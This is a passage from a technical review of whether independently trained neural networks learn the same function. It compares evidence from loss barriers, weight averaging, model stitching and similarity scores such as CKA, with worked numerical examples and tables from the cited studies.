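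Batch size is the most plausible explanation for what remains. The larger models averaged their gradients over about ten times as much text at each step, which makes each update less random, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* gives this as the reason for its small spread. It also averaged every score over six checkpoints from the second half of training. This changed little for most tasks, but on BLiMP the measured benefit of an experimental training method differed by 1.5 points on average between the last checkpoint and the six-checkpoint mean. Some of the apparent variation between seeds is therefore variation between checkpoints within a run.

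Model size may have contributed, but the two studies also used different data, architectures and amounts of training. The larger models saw only a fifth as much text, which on this view should have left them further apart. Neither comparison varied batch size or model size alone, so together they do not establish that the spread narrows with scale.

The largest published comparison of pretraining runs from one recipe appears to be a 2024 study by Madaan and colleagues. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the study trained ten models with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 architecture from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each. Madaan and colleagues analysed 21 checkpoints from training but did not release them, so other researchers cannot measure the KL divergence between the models or compare their answers question by question. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* also trained models with 7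 billion weights, but used only one seed for each training method. It reports that pretraining often uses tens of trillions of tokens, roughly a hundred times what Madaan and colleagues used for each model.

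## Whether a low-loss path means two networks compute the same function

A low-loss path between two networks does not by itself show that they compute the same function. The main evidence that independent runs reach one solution is the zero-barrier line that Ainsworth and colleagues found between reordered ResNets. But a loss barrier describes how the networks between two runs perform on a particular dataset, and it does not compare the two runs' answers. Inferring that the runs compute the same function requires assuming that the line stays low only if the networks at its ends work alike. Two studies from 2022 made this assumption plausible, but later work shows that it fails for wide networks.

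### Barriers between models that generalize differently

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tuned BERT models released by McCoy and colleagues, all of which started from the same pretrained weights. They chose the five models that did best and the five that did worst on the HANS sentence pairs that expose the same-words shortcut, then measured the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences along straight lines between pairs of models. The loss stayed low between models from the same group but usually rose between a good model and a poor one, even though all of them score almost equally on MNLI.

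The convexity gap was introduced to sort the models into groups. It is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five points along a line is 1.0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0. The loss never rises above the endpoints, so the ordinary barrier is zero, but it rises by 0.5 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.5.

Grouping the models by this gap gave two clusters, and a model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the steepness of the loss around the model did. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as a bag of words. Models in the larger cluster take grammar into account but tend to rely on a different shortcut, accepting any complete phrase of the first sentence as true. For example, they may conclude from "If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" that the doctor left. Models that judge whether two questions are paraphrases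 also formed clusters, which predicted their performance on a stress test with reordered words. As fine-tuning went on, models near the middle of a cluster moved further into it, so longer training would not have merged the clusters.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unchanged. A classifier that recognizes planes by their shape differs in this sense from one that recognizes them by the blue sky, because a new background raises the loss of only the second. They conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture.

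In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, at a position that depended on the class, so that a network could predict the label from the box alone. They trained some ResNet-18 classifiers with the boxes and some without. No straight low-loss line joined the two kinds of network, even after their units were reordered, but curved low-loss paths were easy to find. A curved path can therefore join networks that use different evidence to classify images.

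Fine-tuning often failed to stop networks from relying on the box. When 60% of the original training pictures had boxes, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 2,500 pictures without them, at a small learning rate. It then scored 75.8% on pictures without a box, but only 17.5% when the box was in a random place. When they swapped the picture and kept the box, the network gave the answer indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. In a related test, networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to the original. Lubana and colleagues then designed a training method that pushes the network away from the original until a barrier appears, and also rewards it for ignoring the box. With this method, the network scored 74.1% without a box and 73.4% with a randomly placed one, and it gave the box's answer only 8.75% of the time when the picture was swapped.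 Neither the barrier nor the reward was enough on its own.

Neither study compares independent training runs that use the same procedure. Juneja and colleagues' models start from the same pretrained model, and Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned networks start from the networks they are compared with. The networks trained with and without boxes differ in their data as well as their seed. The studies do show that closely related networks often behave differently when a loss barrier separates them.

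### Averaging wide networks without reordering them

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers from separate starting points and averaged their weights without reordering the neurons. The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width and came close to that of the original networks, even though researchers who accepted the original conjecture had assumed that width helps because a wide layer offers more ways to order its neurons.

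The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points, as a mean and standard deviation over three pairs. Weight matching reorders one network's neurons to resemble the other's.

| Network | Width | Dataset | No reordering | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers | 16 times | MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers | 16 times | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
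| VGG-11 | 16 times | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 times | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Weight matching helped only on MNIST. With three pairs and such wide spreads, the difference for ResNet-20 could be chance, but the results give no sign that reordering the neurons helps these networks. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did no harm either. Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier for matched ResNet-20s of the same width, so whether matching works apparently depends on the training recipe.

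These figures concern accuracy. The loss of the averaged network at the midpoint stayed well above that of the original networks, because the averaged network spread its probabilities too evenly over the classes. The line is therefore not flat under the strict definition of a loss barrier, which allows no correction. Ito and colleagues corrected the probabilities by multiplying all the raw class scores by one number before applying softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. This temperature correction doesn't change any predicted label. They chose the number using 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the rest, where the corrected barriers without reordering were between 0.013 and 0.087.

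The evidence also comes only from small images. Ito and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the effect needs networks too wide to train easily on anything larger. Nobody has shown the effect in language models.

### Two networks inside one

Ito and colleagues found that the averaged network works as an ensemble of the two originals. Let λ be the share of network A in the mix. In the ideal case, the output of layer ℓ in the merged network is

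λ^ℓ × (A's output at layer ℓ) + (1 − λ)^ℓ × (B's output at layer ℓ)

For the average of networks A and B to run both networks' computations separately, two conditions must hold. Applying one network's weights to the other's activations must give a result close to zero, and applying ReLU to the sum of the two networks' signals must give the same result as applying it to each signal and then adding. Both conditions hold if the networks use different neurons. For example, if A uses only the left half of the neurons in a wide layer and B only the right half, averaging halves every weight, but neither computation affects the other.

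To work out the midpoint between two three-layer networks, we write a₁, a₂, a₃ for the first network's outputs at each layer and b₁, b₂, b₃ for the second's.

1. The averaged first layer has half of A's weights plus half of B's, so it produces ½(a₁ + b₁).
2. The second layer's weights are also halved, and they act on an input that is already halved. The result has four parts: A's weights on a₁, B's weights on b₁, A's weights on b₁ and B's weights on a₁, each multiplied by ¼. The last two parts are close to zero, which leaves ¼(a₂ + b₂).
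3. The third layer halves everything again and produces ⅛(a₃ + b₃).

Each network therefore has a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/2 in an ordinary ensemble of two. If both networks score "cat" 6 points above "dog" for a picture, each gives "cat" a probability of 99.8%. In the merged network, the lead is (6 + 6) ÷ 8 = 1.5 points, and the probability falls to 82%. The label is still right, but the loss is higher. The temperature correction multiplies the scores by 4, which restores the 6-point lead.

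Away from the midpoint, one network soon dominates. With three layers and a mix of 75% A and 25% B, the two networks' outputs are weighted by 0.75³ and 0.25³, a ratio of 27 to 1. With 11 layers, a mix of 60% A and 40% B gives a ratio of about 86 to 1. In the ideal case, the networks along the line therefore make almost exactly the same predictions as A until close to the middle, and as B soon after it. The function can change completely along the line while accuracy hardly changes.

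The measurements fit this account. In the widest networks, the merged network's scores pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' scores. Most neurons in a wide layer were nearly inactive, and the two networks' active neurons overlapped less as width increased. Ito and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step and so leaves a wide network with few active neurons. When they cut the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned.

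They also considered a simpler explanation, that a wide network tolerates almost any change to its weights. They moved one network's weights in a random direction, by the distance to the other network, and its accuracy barely fell. But its hidden activations also stayed nearly the same, whereas those of two separately trained networks differed. Tolerance to weight changes also would not explain why the merged network's scores shrink.

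After weight matching, the barrier is low because the two sets of weights are close, and their average therefore stays close to both. The ensemble account instead requires the two networks to be almost unrelated in each layer, so the two explanations cannot both fully apply to the same pair.

### Connected networks that disagree

If the midpoint is an ensemble of the two networks, its loss can be low however much they disagree. The usual loss for classifiers is convex in the scores, so averaging two networks' scores never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and network A favours "cat" by 4 points while network B favours "dog" by 2. Their losses are 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07. The averaged scores favour "cat" by 1 point, for a loss of 0.31, so the disagreement here lowers the midpoint's loss below the average instead of creating a barrier.

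*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) turned this account into a method for narrower networks. The method reorders neurons, as weight matching does, but with the opposite aim. It looks for the order in which each network's weights respond least to the other network's activations, so that the two computations stay separate. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over three pairs of networks, for the version that uses activations from 1% of the training images.

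| Network and dataset | Originals | Plain average | Weight matching | Keeping the networks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, twice the width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

Plain averaging still loses 13 points on CIFAR-100 at 32 times the usual width, so harder datasets seem to need more width. But even VGG-11s of ordinary width merge without loss with an order that keeps the networks apart.

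The same method merged networks that had learned different tasks. One network had trained on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. Both had ten outputs, so the same output stood for a digit in one and a garment in the other. On the two test sets combined, the merged network's scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the average of the two networks' scores, where 1 means the same direction. The method was also tested on networks that had each trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For ResNet-20s at 16 times the usual width, the merged network reached 83.3% accuracy, against 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in all these tests, presumably because the networks had few similar neurons to match.

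Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai added the two networks' weights instead of averaging them, so these merged networks do not lie on the line between the originals. Adding keeps the scores from shrinking with depth. In the ideal case, averaging would give the same labels, because the scores would differ only by a constant factor. They also measured the loss across the triangle formed by two VGG-11s trained on the same CIFAR-10 data and their sum, and it was low throughout after temperature correction. Networks with different functions can therefore share a low-loss region, and a successful merge is not evidence that the two networks compute the same function.

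### Functions that agree only on the data

Two networks joined by a low-loss path can also differ on inputs outside the dataset, because the loss is measured only on the dataset. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equally bright in every training picture, and one network computes 2x₁ while another computes 2x₂. On the data they give identical outputs, and so does every network on the straight line between their weights, so the barrier is exactly zero. For a new picture with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, one network returns 2 and the other returns 0. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their conjecture applies only to networks that are not joined by a straight low-loss path, so it does not rule out such a path between dissimilar networks. They note that any two solutions of a linear system can be joined, whatever inputs each relies on.

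Something similar happens in practice between two fine-tuned BERT models that both use the same-words shortcut. Along the line between them, the loss on MNLI stays low, but the loss on HANS is markedly lower partway along than at either end. The models on this line therefore differ in how they treat unfamiliar sentences, even though their loss on familiar ones is similar.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies weight changes that leave a network's outputs the same on the data but not elsewhere. It focuses on neuron identifiability, meaning that each neuron takes on the same role in every run. Ordinary networks lack this property because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable. One can try to create it by freezing some weights at the same values in every run. If each neuron has a different pattern of frozen weights, one can prove that no reordering of the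 neurons preserves the function for all inputs. One might then expect independent runs to be linearly connected without alignment.

Whether freezing some weights lowers the loss barrier between networks depends on the frozen values. When Bürgin and colleagues froze the weights at zero, which removes the same connections in every run, the barriers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without reordering stayed high. Freezing them at large random values nearly eliminated the barriers in plain networks and lowered them in ResNets. The proof covers all possible inputs, but the datasets contain only some of them. A neuron that has lost its connection to one pixel can get the same information from a neighbouring pixel that varies with it, so on this data it can still take over another neuron's role.

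Bürgin and colleagues measure how hard such a takeover is by the size of the weights that a neuron needs to compute a given function. Training with weight decay favours small weights, so if a function is cheap for one neuron and expensive for another, the first tends to get it in every run. Two experiments show how this depends on the data:

- In one, each example had two random numbers, copied into between one and ten of 20 input positions, and every run lacked the same 85% of input connections on average. If each number occupies one position, a neuron has an 85% chance of being unable to read it. With ten copies the chance falls to about 20%, so most neurons can do one another's work. Two runs could be averaged without reordering when there was one copy, but a high barrier separated them when there were many.
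- In the other, a hidden layer of 64 neurons had large frozen weights, and the data varied in 2, 8 or 32 independent directions. The accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively, averaged over two pairs of networks. With few directions, many neurons are close substitutes on the data.

This complicates the view that independent runs differ only in the order of their neurons. The set of changes that preserve a network's outputs on its data is much larger than the set that preserve its outputs on all inputs, and two runs can differ by any change in the larger set. The runs would then agree on inputs like that data but might disagree on others, as the underspecification view predicts.

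Large frozen weights also restrict what the networks can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer network in this regime stays close to its random starting features and cannot fit some functions well. A low barrier between such networks is partly due to the frozen weights the designer gave both.

### What a barrier can establish

A loss barrier near zero between independently trained networks is weak evidence that they compute the same function. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss that does not change too abruptly, the barrier is at most a constant times the average gap between the merged network's outputs and the weighted average of the two original networks' outputs. This bound does not depend on how much the two networks disagree, so it allows a low barrier between networks that compute different functions. Two classifiers can disagree only on inputs where at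 least one of them is wrong, so accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs whether or not a low-loss path connects them.

Activations in the averaged network at the midpoint of the path keep their size if the two networks are nearly identical after their neurons are reordered, but shrink at every layer if the networks are unrelated. The matched neurons that Jordan and colleagues averaged kept about 70% of their variance in the first layer, where uncorrelated neurons would have kept 50%. The low barriers in their experiments may therefore arise partly because the networks are alike and partly because the averaged network stores them side by side.

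A high barrier between independent runs is also hard to interpret, because even after reordering it may only mean that the order was wrong. Weight matching left VGG-11s of ordinary width about 6 points below their originals, while the order that keeps the networks apart left no gap. Cutting the weight decay also brought barriers back, and nothing in the ensemble account implies that this made the runs disagree more. These cases make Lubana and colleagues' conjecture less useful as a practical test, because it applies only if no symmetry of the architecture removes the barrier, and no search can establish that for a deep network.

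A high barrier is the strongest evidence of a functional difference when the networks share a checkpoint. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons of their BERT models, the method kept the existing order, so mismatched neuron order probably didn't cause the barriers. The clusters of models that the barriers separated also behaved differently on two tasks. But the barrier may not add much to simpler measurements, since the distance between the models' weights gave similar clusters, and the clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary MNLI performance. Tran and colleagues could not connect transformers trained separately on large datasets. There is no similar evidence against mismatched neuron order for those models, so their barriers leave open whether the networks compute different functions.

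## What stitching shows about interchangeable parts

Stitching tests whether the early layers of one network, the sender, can replace the early layers of another, the receiver. It leaves both networks' weights unchanged, whereas interpolating between two networks changes all their weights at once and gives a result that depends on how their neurons line up.

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
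2. Cut both at the same layer. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Insert a small connector between the two pieces. In plain networks it is usually a linear map. In image networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies one linear map separately at every position in the picture.
4. Train only the connector, usually on the task's own loss.
5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new data. The stitching penalty is the receiver's original accuracy minus this figure.

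Repeating the procedure at each layer gives a penalty for each depth. A linear connector can undo any reordering or rescaling of the first network's neurons, so stitching avoids the problem of arbitrary neuron order, which makes loss barriers hard to interpret.

### From "Franken-CNNs" to the Anna Karenina claim

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether the differences between retrained image networks are "genuine or just apparent". They called the joined networks "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN is a convolutional network, the standard type for images). They defined two representations as equivalent if some map turns the first into the second for every image. Such a map always exists if the first representation keeps all the information in the image, so the useful test is whether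 a simple map is enough.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to test two extreme views of training. In the "snowflakes" view, every run produces its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks are alike inside, so their parts should be interchangeable, and the early layers of a better network should improve a weaker one.

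| What differed | Networks compared | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Six architectures, CIFAR-10 | Penalty of at most 3 percentage points at any layer |
| Training objective (with labels or self-supervised) | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Penalty of at most 5 points |
| Training data (5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 pictures) | Receiver trained on 10,000 | More data improved the receiver; less data hurt it, mostly in the middle layers |
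| Width (a quarter, normal or double) | ResNet-18 | Wider senders improved narrower receivers, but not the reverse |
| Labels (only "animal" or "object", or partly random) | Receiver trained on normal labels | The first half of the layers worked as well as the receiver's own |

Self-supervised networks learn their representations without labels, and here only a simple classifier on top was trained with labels. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures also stitched well. Bansal and colleagues conjectured that almost any two networks from the same training procedure can be stitched at every layer with little loss, a property they call stitching connectivity. They think training favours solutions with essentially the same internal representations, even though a large network could fit its data in many other ways.

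The penalties are small but not negligible. For a classifier that is wrong on 5% of pictures, a 3-point penalty means 60% more mistakes. A stitched network could also match its receiver's accuracy while making different mistakes.

### What the connector, the loss and the baseline change

A powerful enough connector could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high at deep layers but low at early ones, so success at an early layer is weak evidence that two networks learned similar things. Retraining all the receiver's layers after the cut was far too lenient a test because it could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. The exact size of the connecting convolution hardly mattered. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025)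 also proposes using a random sender to measure how much unwanted learning the connector does. Even a "small" connector can have many weights; the one Bansal and colleagues used for a vision transformer was a 768 × 768 matrix, or about 590,000 weights.

The connector's training loss determines what counts as a match:

- Hard-label matching trains the joined network to give the correct answers.
- Soft-label matching trains it to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities.
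- Direct matching ignores the output and trains the connector to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut.

Training the stitching layer on hard labels is the most permissive option, because any way of reaching the right answer counts. Direct matching is much stricter and can penalize differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours direct matching as a compromise between comparing structure and comparing function.

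Whether stitching counts as a success can depend on the baseline. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, which changes the textures of pictures so that only shapes are informative, into an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The joined network's accuracy on stylized pictures ranged from 10.6% at the earliest cut to 49.2% at the last. At every cut, stitching failed when compared with the classifier's own 76.1% accuracy on ordinary pictures but succeeded when compared with its 7.2% on stylized ones.

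### When colour and shape coincide

Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle (class 1) or a blue square (class 2). Network A uses colour, and its representation at the cut is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Network B uses shape, with +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and its last layer outputs "class 1" when the number is positive. To stitch A into B, the connector multiplies A's number by w and adds b. On the training pictures A's number always equals B's, so w = 1 and b = 0 give a penalty of zero.

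| Picture | A's number | B's number | B's answer | Stitched network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | Class 1 | Class 2 |

If the test pictures are also red circles and blue squares, the test does not reveal the difference. On red squares and blue circles, the stitched network always gives a different answer from B. A stricter loss would not help, because the connector already reproduces B's activations exactly on the training pictures.

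Stitching fails if the label follows shape, and colour and shape vary independently in the pictures used to train and test the connector. A's number then contains no information about the label, so the stitched network scores 50%, while B scores 100%. If colour and shape coincide in 90% of the pictures, the stitched network scores 90%, 10 points below B. Both results assume that A's early layers have discarded shape. In a real network, the early layers may keep shape information that the later layers ignore, and a connector could then recover it.

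Smith and colleagues ran a version of this with ResNet-18 networks and handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained the connectors on pictures in which each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour gave the answer. Some of the networks had learned from pictures in which only one of these cues was useful. The table gives percentage accuracy on pictures where the cues coincide, for networks cut near the start.

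| Network trained on pictures where | Alone | As sender into the digit network | As receiver from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit coincide | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| Only the digit predicts the label | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Only the colour predicts the label | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| There is colour but no digit | 68.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

The digit network scores 97.8% alone, and stitching it to every sender raised its accuracy, even when the sender had learned only colour. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the connector does more than align two representations. The receiver stitched to itself would be a fairer baseline than the receiver alone.

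At such an early cut, the sender has discarded little of the image, so both cues may still be available. But the network trained on colour with irrelevant digits also beat the baseline at every later cut. To rule out leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues took a network trained on grey digits and fed it plain colour patches through a sender trained on them. The connector learned to turn each colour into a digit. The joined network scored 100%, while the receiver alone had scored 99.0% on digits.

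This last experiment fails the check that Bansal and colleagues used, because an untrained sender also reached 100% at every layer. A careful user of stitching would have concluded that the task was too easy to be informative. Smith and colleagues conclude more broadly that a connector needs only well-separated clusters, one per class, and can send each cluster wherever the receiver will give it the right label.

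Stitching can reach high accuracy even when artificial activations replace the sender. In one experiment, these activations were random points, one per class with a little noise around it, stitched into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two cuts, 96.6% at the third and 100% at the rest, compared with the ResNet-50's 76.1% on real pictures. In a smaller network, spreading the points further around their centres lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. A digit classifier could also be stitched to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 2, although this worked fully only in later layers.

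The cluster explanation may also account for an odd result in *Model Stitching*, where the late layers of one small ResNet fed successfully into much earlier layers of another. It also weakens the idea that a sender is better than the layers it replaces if it improves the receiver. In the table, the network trained on colour patches and the digit network each improve the other, so by that reasoning each would be better than the other. This objection applies less to the width results, since wider networks improved narrower ones but not the reverse.

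Two independent runs could be stitched with a low penalty even if they rely on different cues that coincide in the training data. Relying on different cues is one way that runs come to disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. The most informative cuts are probably in the middle of the network, where an untrained sender no longer works and the activations have not yet collapsed into one cluster per class. A high penalty is also inconclusive, because training may have failed to find a good connector.

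### Why one direction is not enough

Almudévar and Ortega connect the stitching penalty to usable information, which is the information that a limited set of predictors can extract from a representation. For example, if the receiver's loss is 0.30 on its own representation and 0.42 with the best connector, the difference of 0.12 is the usable information about the answer that is in the receiver's representation but not in the sender's. If the stitched loss is equal to or lower than the receiver's own loss, this missing information is zero.

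A stitching penalty of zero in one direction shows only that the sender has all the information the receiver needs, and the sender may have much more. For example, one can always stitch a layer's input into its output, because the layer itself is a perfect connector. The reverse usually fails because layers discard information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good connector in each direction. They divide the stitched accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy, repeat this with the roles reversed, and use the smaller ratio as the score.

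They tested this on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching in the two directions often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed widely. Using the same networks, they also found that similarity was almost always at least as high on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 as on its 100 classes. A ten-class test such as CIFAR-10 is therefore lenient, and two networks that pass it might fail one with finer classes.

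Stitching in both directions still does not distinguish networks that use colour from networks that use shape. In the small example, B can be stitched into A as easily as A into B. In the digit experiment, the network that used only colour reached 99.9 ÷ 97.8 in one direction and 100 ÷ 100 in the other, so the smaller ratio is 1, the score for full similarity. That score is correct by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, because colour and shape contain the same information about the answer on those pictures. The definition does not cover pictures where colour and shape indicate different answers.

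### Testing with inputs that the sender represents identically

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reverse a different direction. They keep the same sender and receiver but work backwards from the sender's representation to the inputs that could have produced it. If the sender represents two pictures identically, the receiver should also treat them alike. Their method changes the pictures that train the connector:

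1. For each training picture, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's representation at the cut is nearly the same as for the original.
2. Train the connector on these generated pictures, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary pictures, and measure how closely its class probabilities match the receiver's.

In the small example, a generated picture that A represents as +1 must be red but can have any shape. If B responds to half of these pictures with +1 and to the other half with −1, the connector still receives +1 every time, so its best output under a squared-error loss is 0. The same happens with blue, and the stitched network agrees with B no more often than chance. If A had used shape, the generated pictures would vary in colour but keep their shape, B would respond consistently, and stitching would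 succeed.

The method cannot work with hard labels, because the label comes from the original picture. The connector therefore never learns how B responds to the generated picture, and w = 1 still fits. Athanasiadis and colleagues used hard-label training to check the generated pictures. It gave about the same results as ordinary stitching, which suggests that the pictures kept the information the sender uses.

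They then stitched four ResNet-18 senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, the same recipe with a different seed, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on pictures where the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four, whichever loss trained the connector. With the generated pictures, agreement declined with depth, least steeply for the classifier itself and more steeply for each later sender in the list. Even a change of seed steepened the decline, and agreement with the pixel-trained network quickly fell to chance.

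A second experiment added pixels that revealed the class and that neither network had seen in training. In ordinary stitching, the connector learned to use these pixels under every loss, although stitching is supposed to rule out this kind of learning. Using the generated pictures greatly reduced the effect, often to almost nothing, but soft-label matching remained more vulnerable in vision transformers.

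In adversarial training, a network learns from pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. A 2023 study by Balogh and Jelasity found that the resulting "robust" networks were functionally similar to ordinary ones, but Athanasiadis and colleagues, using generated pictures, found clear incompatibilities between the two kinds. However, two robust networks trained from different seeds were more alike than two ordinary ones, so how interchangeable independently trained networks are depends partly on the training method.

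Lower agreement between seeds may come more from the unfamiliar inputs than from the networks using different cues in ordinary pictures. The generated pictures begin as noise and may look nothing like a photograph, so two networks could treat every natural picture alike and still respond differently to these. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their measure against. They confirmed the main patterns on VGG-16 and two vision transformers, but all their networks were image classifiers, as were those of Bansal and colleagues and of Almudévar and Ortega. These experiments don't show whether the middle layers of separately trained language models are interchangeable.

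## Whether similarity scores show that representations converge

Stitching requires training a new connector for every pair of layers, and the result depends on how the connector is trained. Similarity scores require no such training. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks, record the activations at one layer of each, and compute a number from them. They have used these scores to compare networks that differ only in random seed and, more often, to test the hypothesis that different kinds of networks converge on one representation as they improve. In both cases, the answer depends heavily on which score they use.

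### What CKA measures

CKA compares the similarities among inputs in one network with the similarities among the same inputs in another. For each network, one subtracts the average representation and then builds a table K, whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their representations. The linear version of the score is

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ ÷ (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

The angle brackets again mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries.

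Suppose that three networks each represent four pictures with two neurons:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Dog | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Truck | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The averages are already zero. The inner products of the cat with the cat, dog, car and truck are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in A, and 2, 0, 0 and −2 in B. The other three rows of each table contain the same numbers in a different order, so the cat's row is enough to calculate CKA. The CKA of A and B is (5 × 2 + 5 × 2) ÷ (√68 × √8) = 20 ÷ 23.3, or 0.86. In C the cat's row is 4, 4, −4 and −4, and the CKA of A and C is 64 ÷ 66, or 0.97.

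CKA stays the same if you shift all the representations together, rotate or reflect them, or multiply them all by the same number. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it either, since that is a kind of rotation or reflection. But it changes if you rescale a single neuron. For example, network B might have the same representations as network A, except that its first neuron is halved. The next layer could cancel this, so A and B could compute exactly the same function. Network C might instead represent cats and dogs identically, so that no later layer could tell them apart. CKA can still rate C as closer to A than B is, because the directions with the most variation dominate the score.

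Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs directions in two representations so that their activations correlate as strongly as possible. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either representation. Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains after one representation is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
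| CKA (1 means identical) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Mean canonical correlation over A's two directions (1 means identical) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling to equal size (0 means identical, 2 is the maximum) | 0.10 | 0.21 |

### Tests on runs that differ in seed

In 2021 Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested the three scores in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They measured the distance from each layer of one BERT model to every layer of both that model and another pretrained from a different seed, and averaged the results over five such pairs. By one form of CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the representation, the seventh layers of two runs were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, the seventh layer was closer to its counterpart in the other run than to the fourth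 or tenth layer of its own network. Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

This test assumes that networks trained from two different seeds learn similar representations, so it can't show that they do. It can only show that the similarity scores lead to opposite conclusions about the same runs.

Next they checked whether each score changes when a representation loses information that matters. They deleted principal components, the directions along which activations vary, from a layer of BERT, starting with the directions of least variation. After each deletion they trained a simple classifier to recognize a sentence's sentiment from what was left. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two seeds. The figures are for BERT's last layer, where the classifier was 80% accurate before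 any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Measured by CKA, the representations of two networks trained from different seeds differ as much as a representation differs from a copy with nearly all its principal components removed. Two seeds can therefore have a high CKA and still differ greatly in their smaller components. Network C in the small example is an extreme case.

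Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks. In each, they collected many representations, took the one with the best accuracy on some task as a reference, and computed the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and how far its accuracy fell below the reference's. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy gap.

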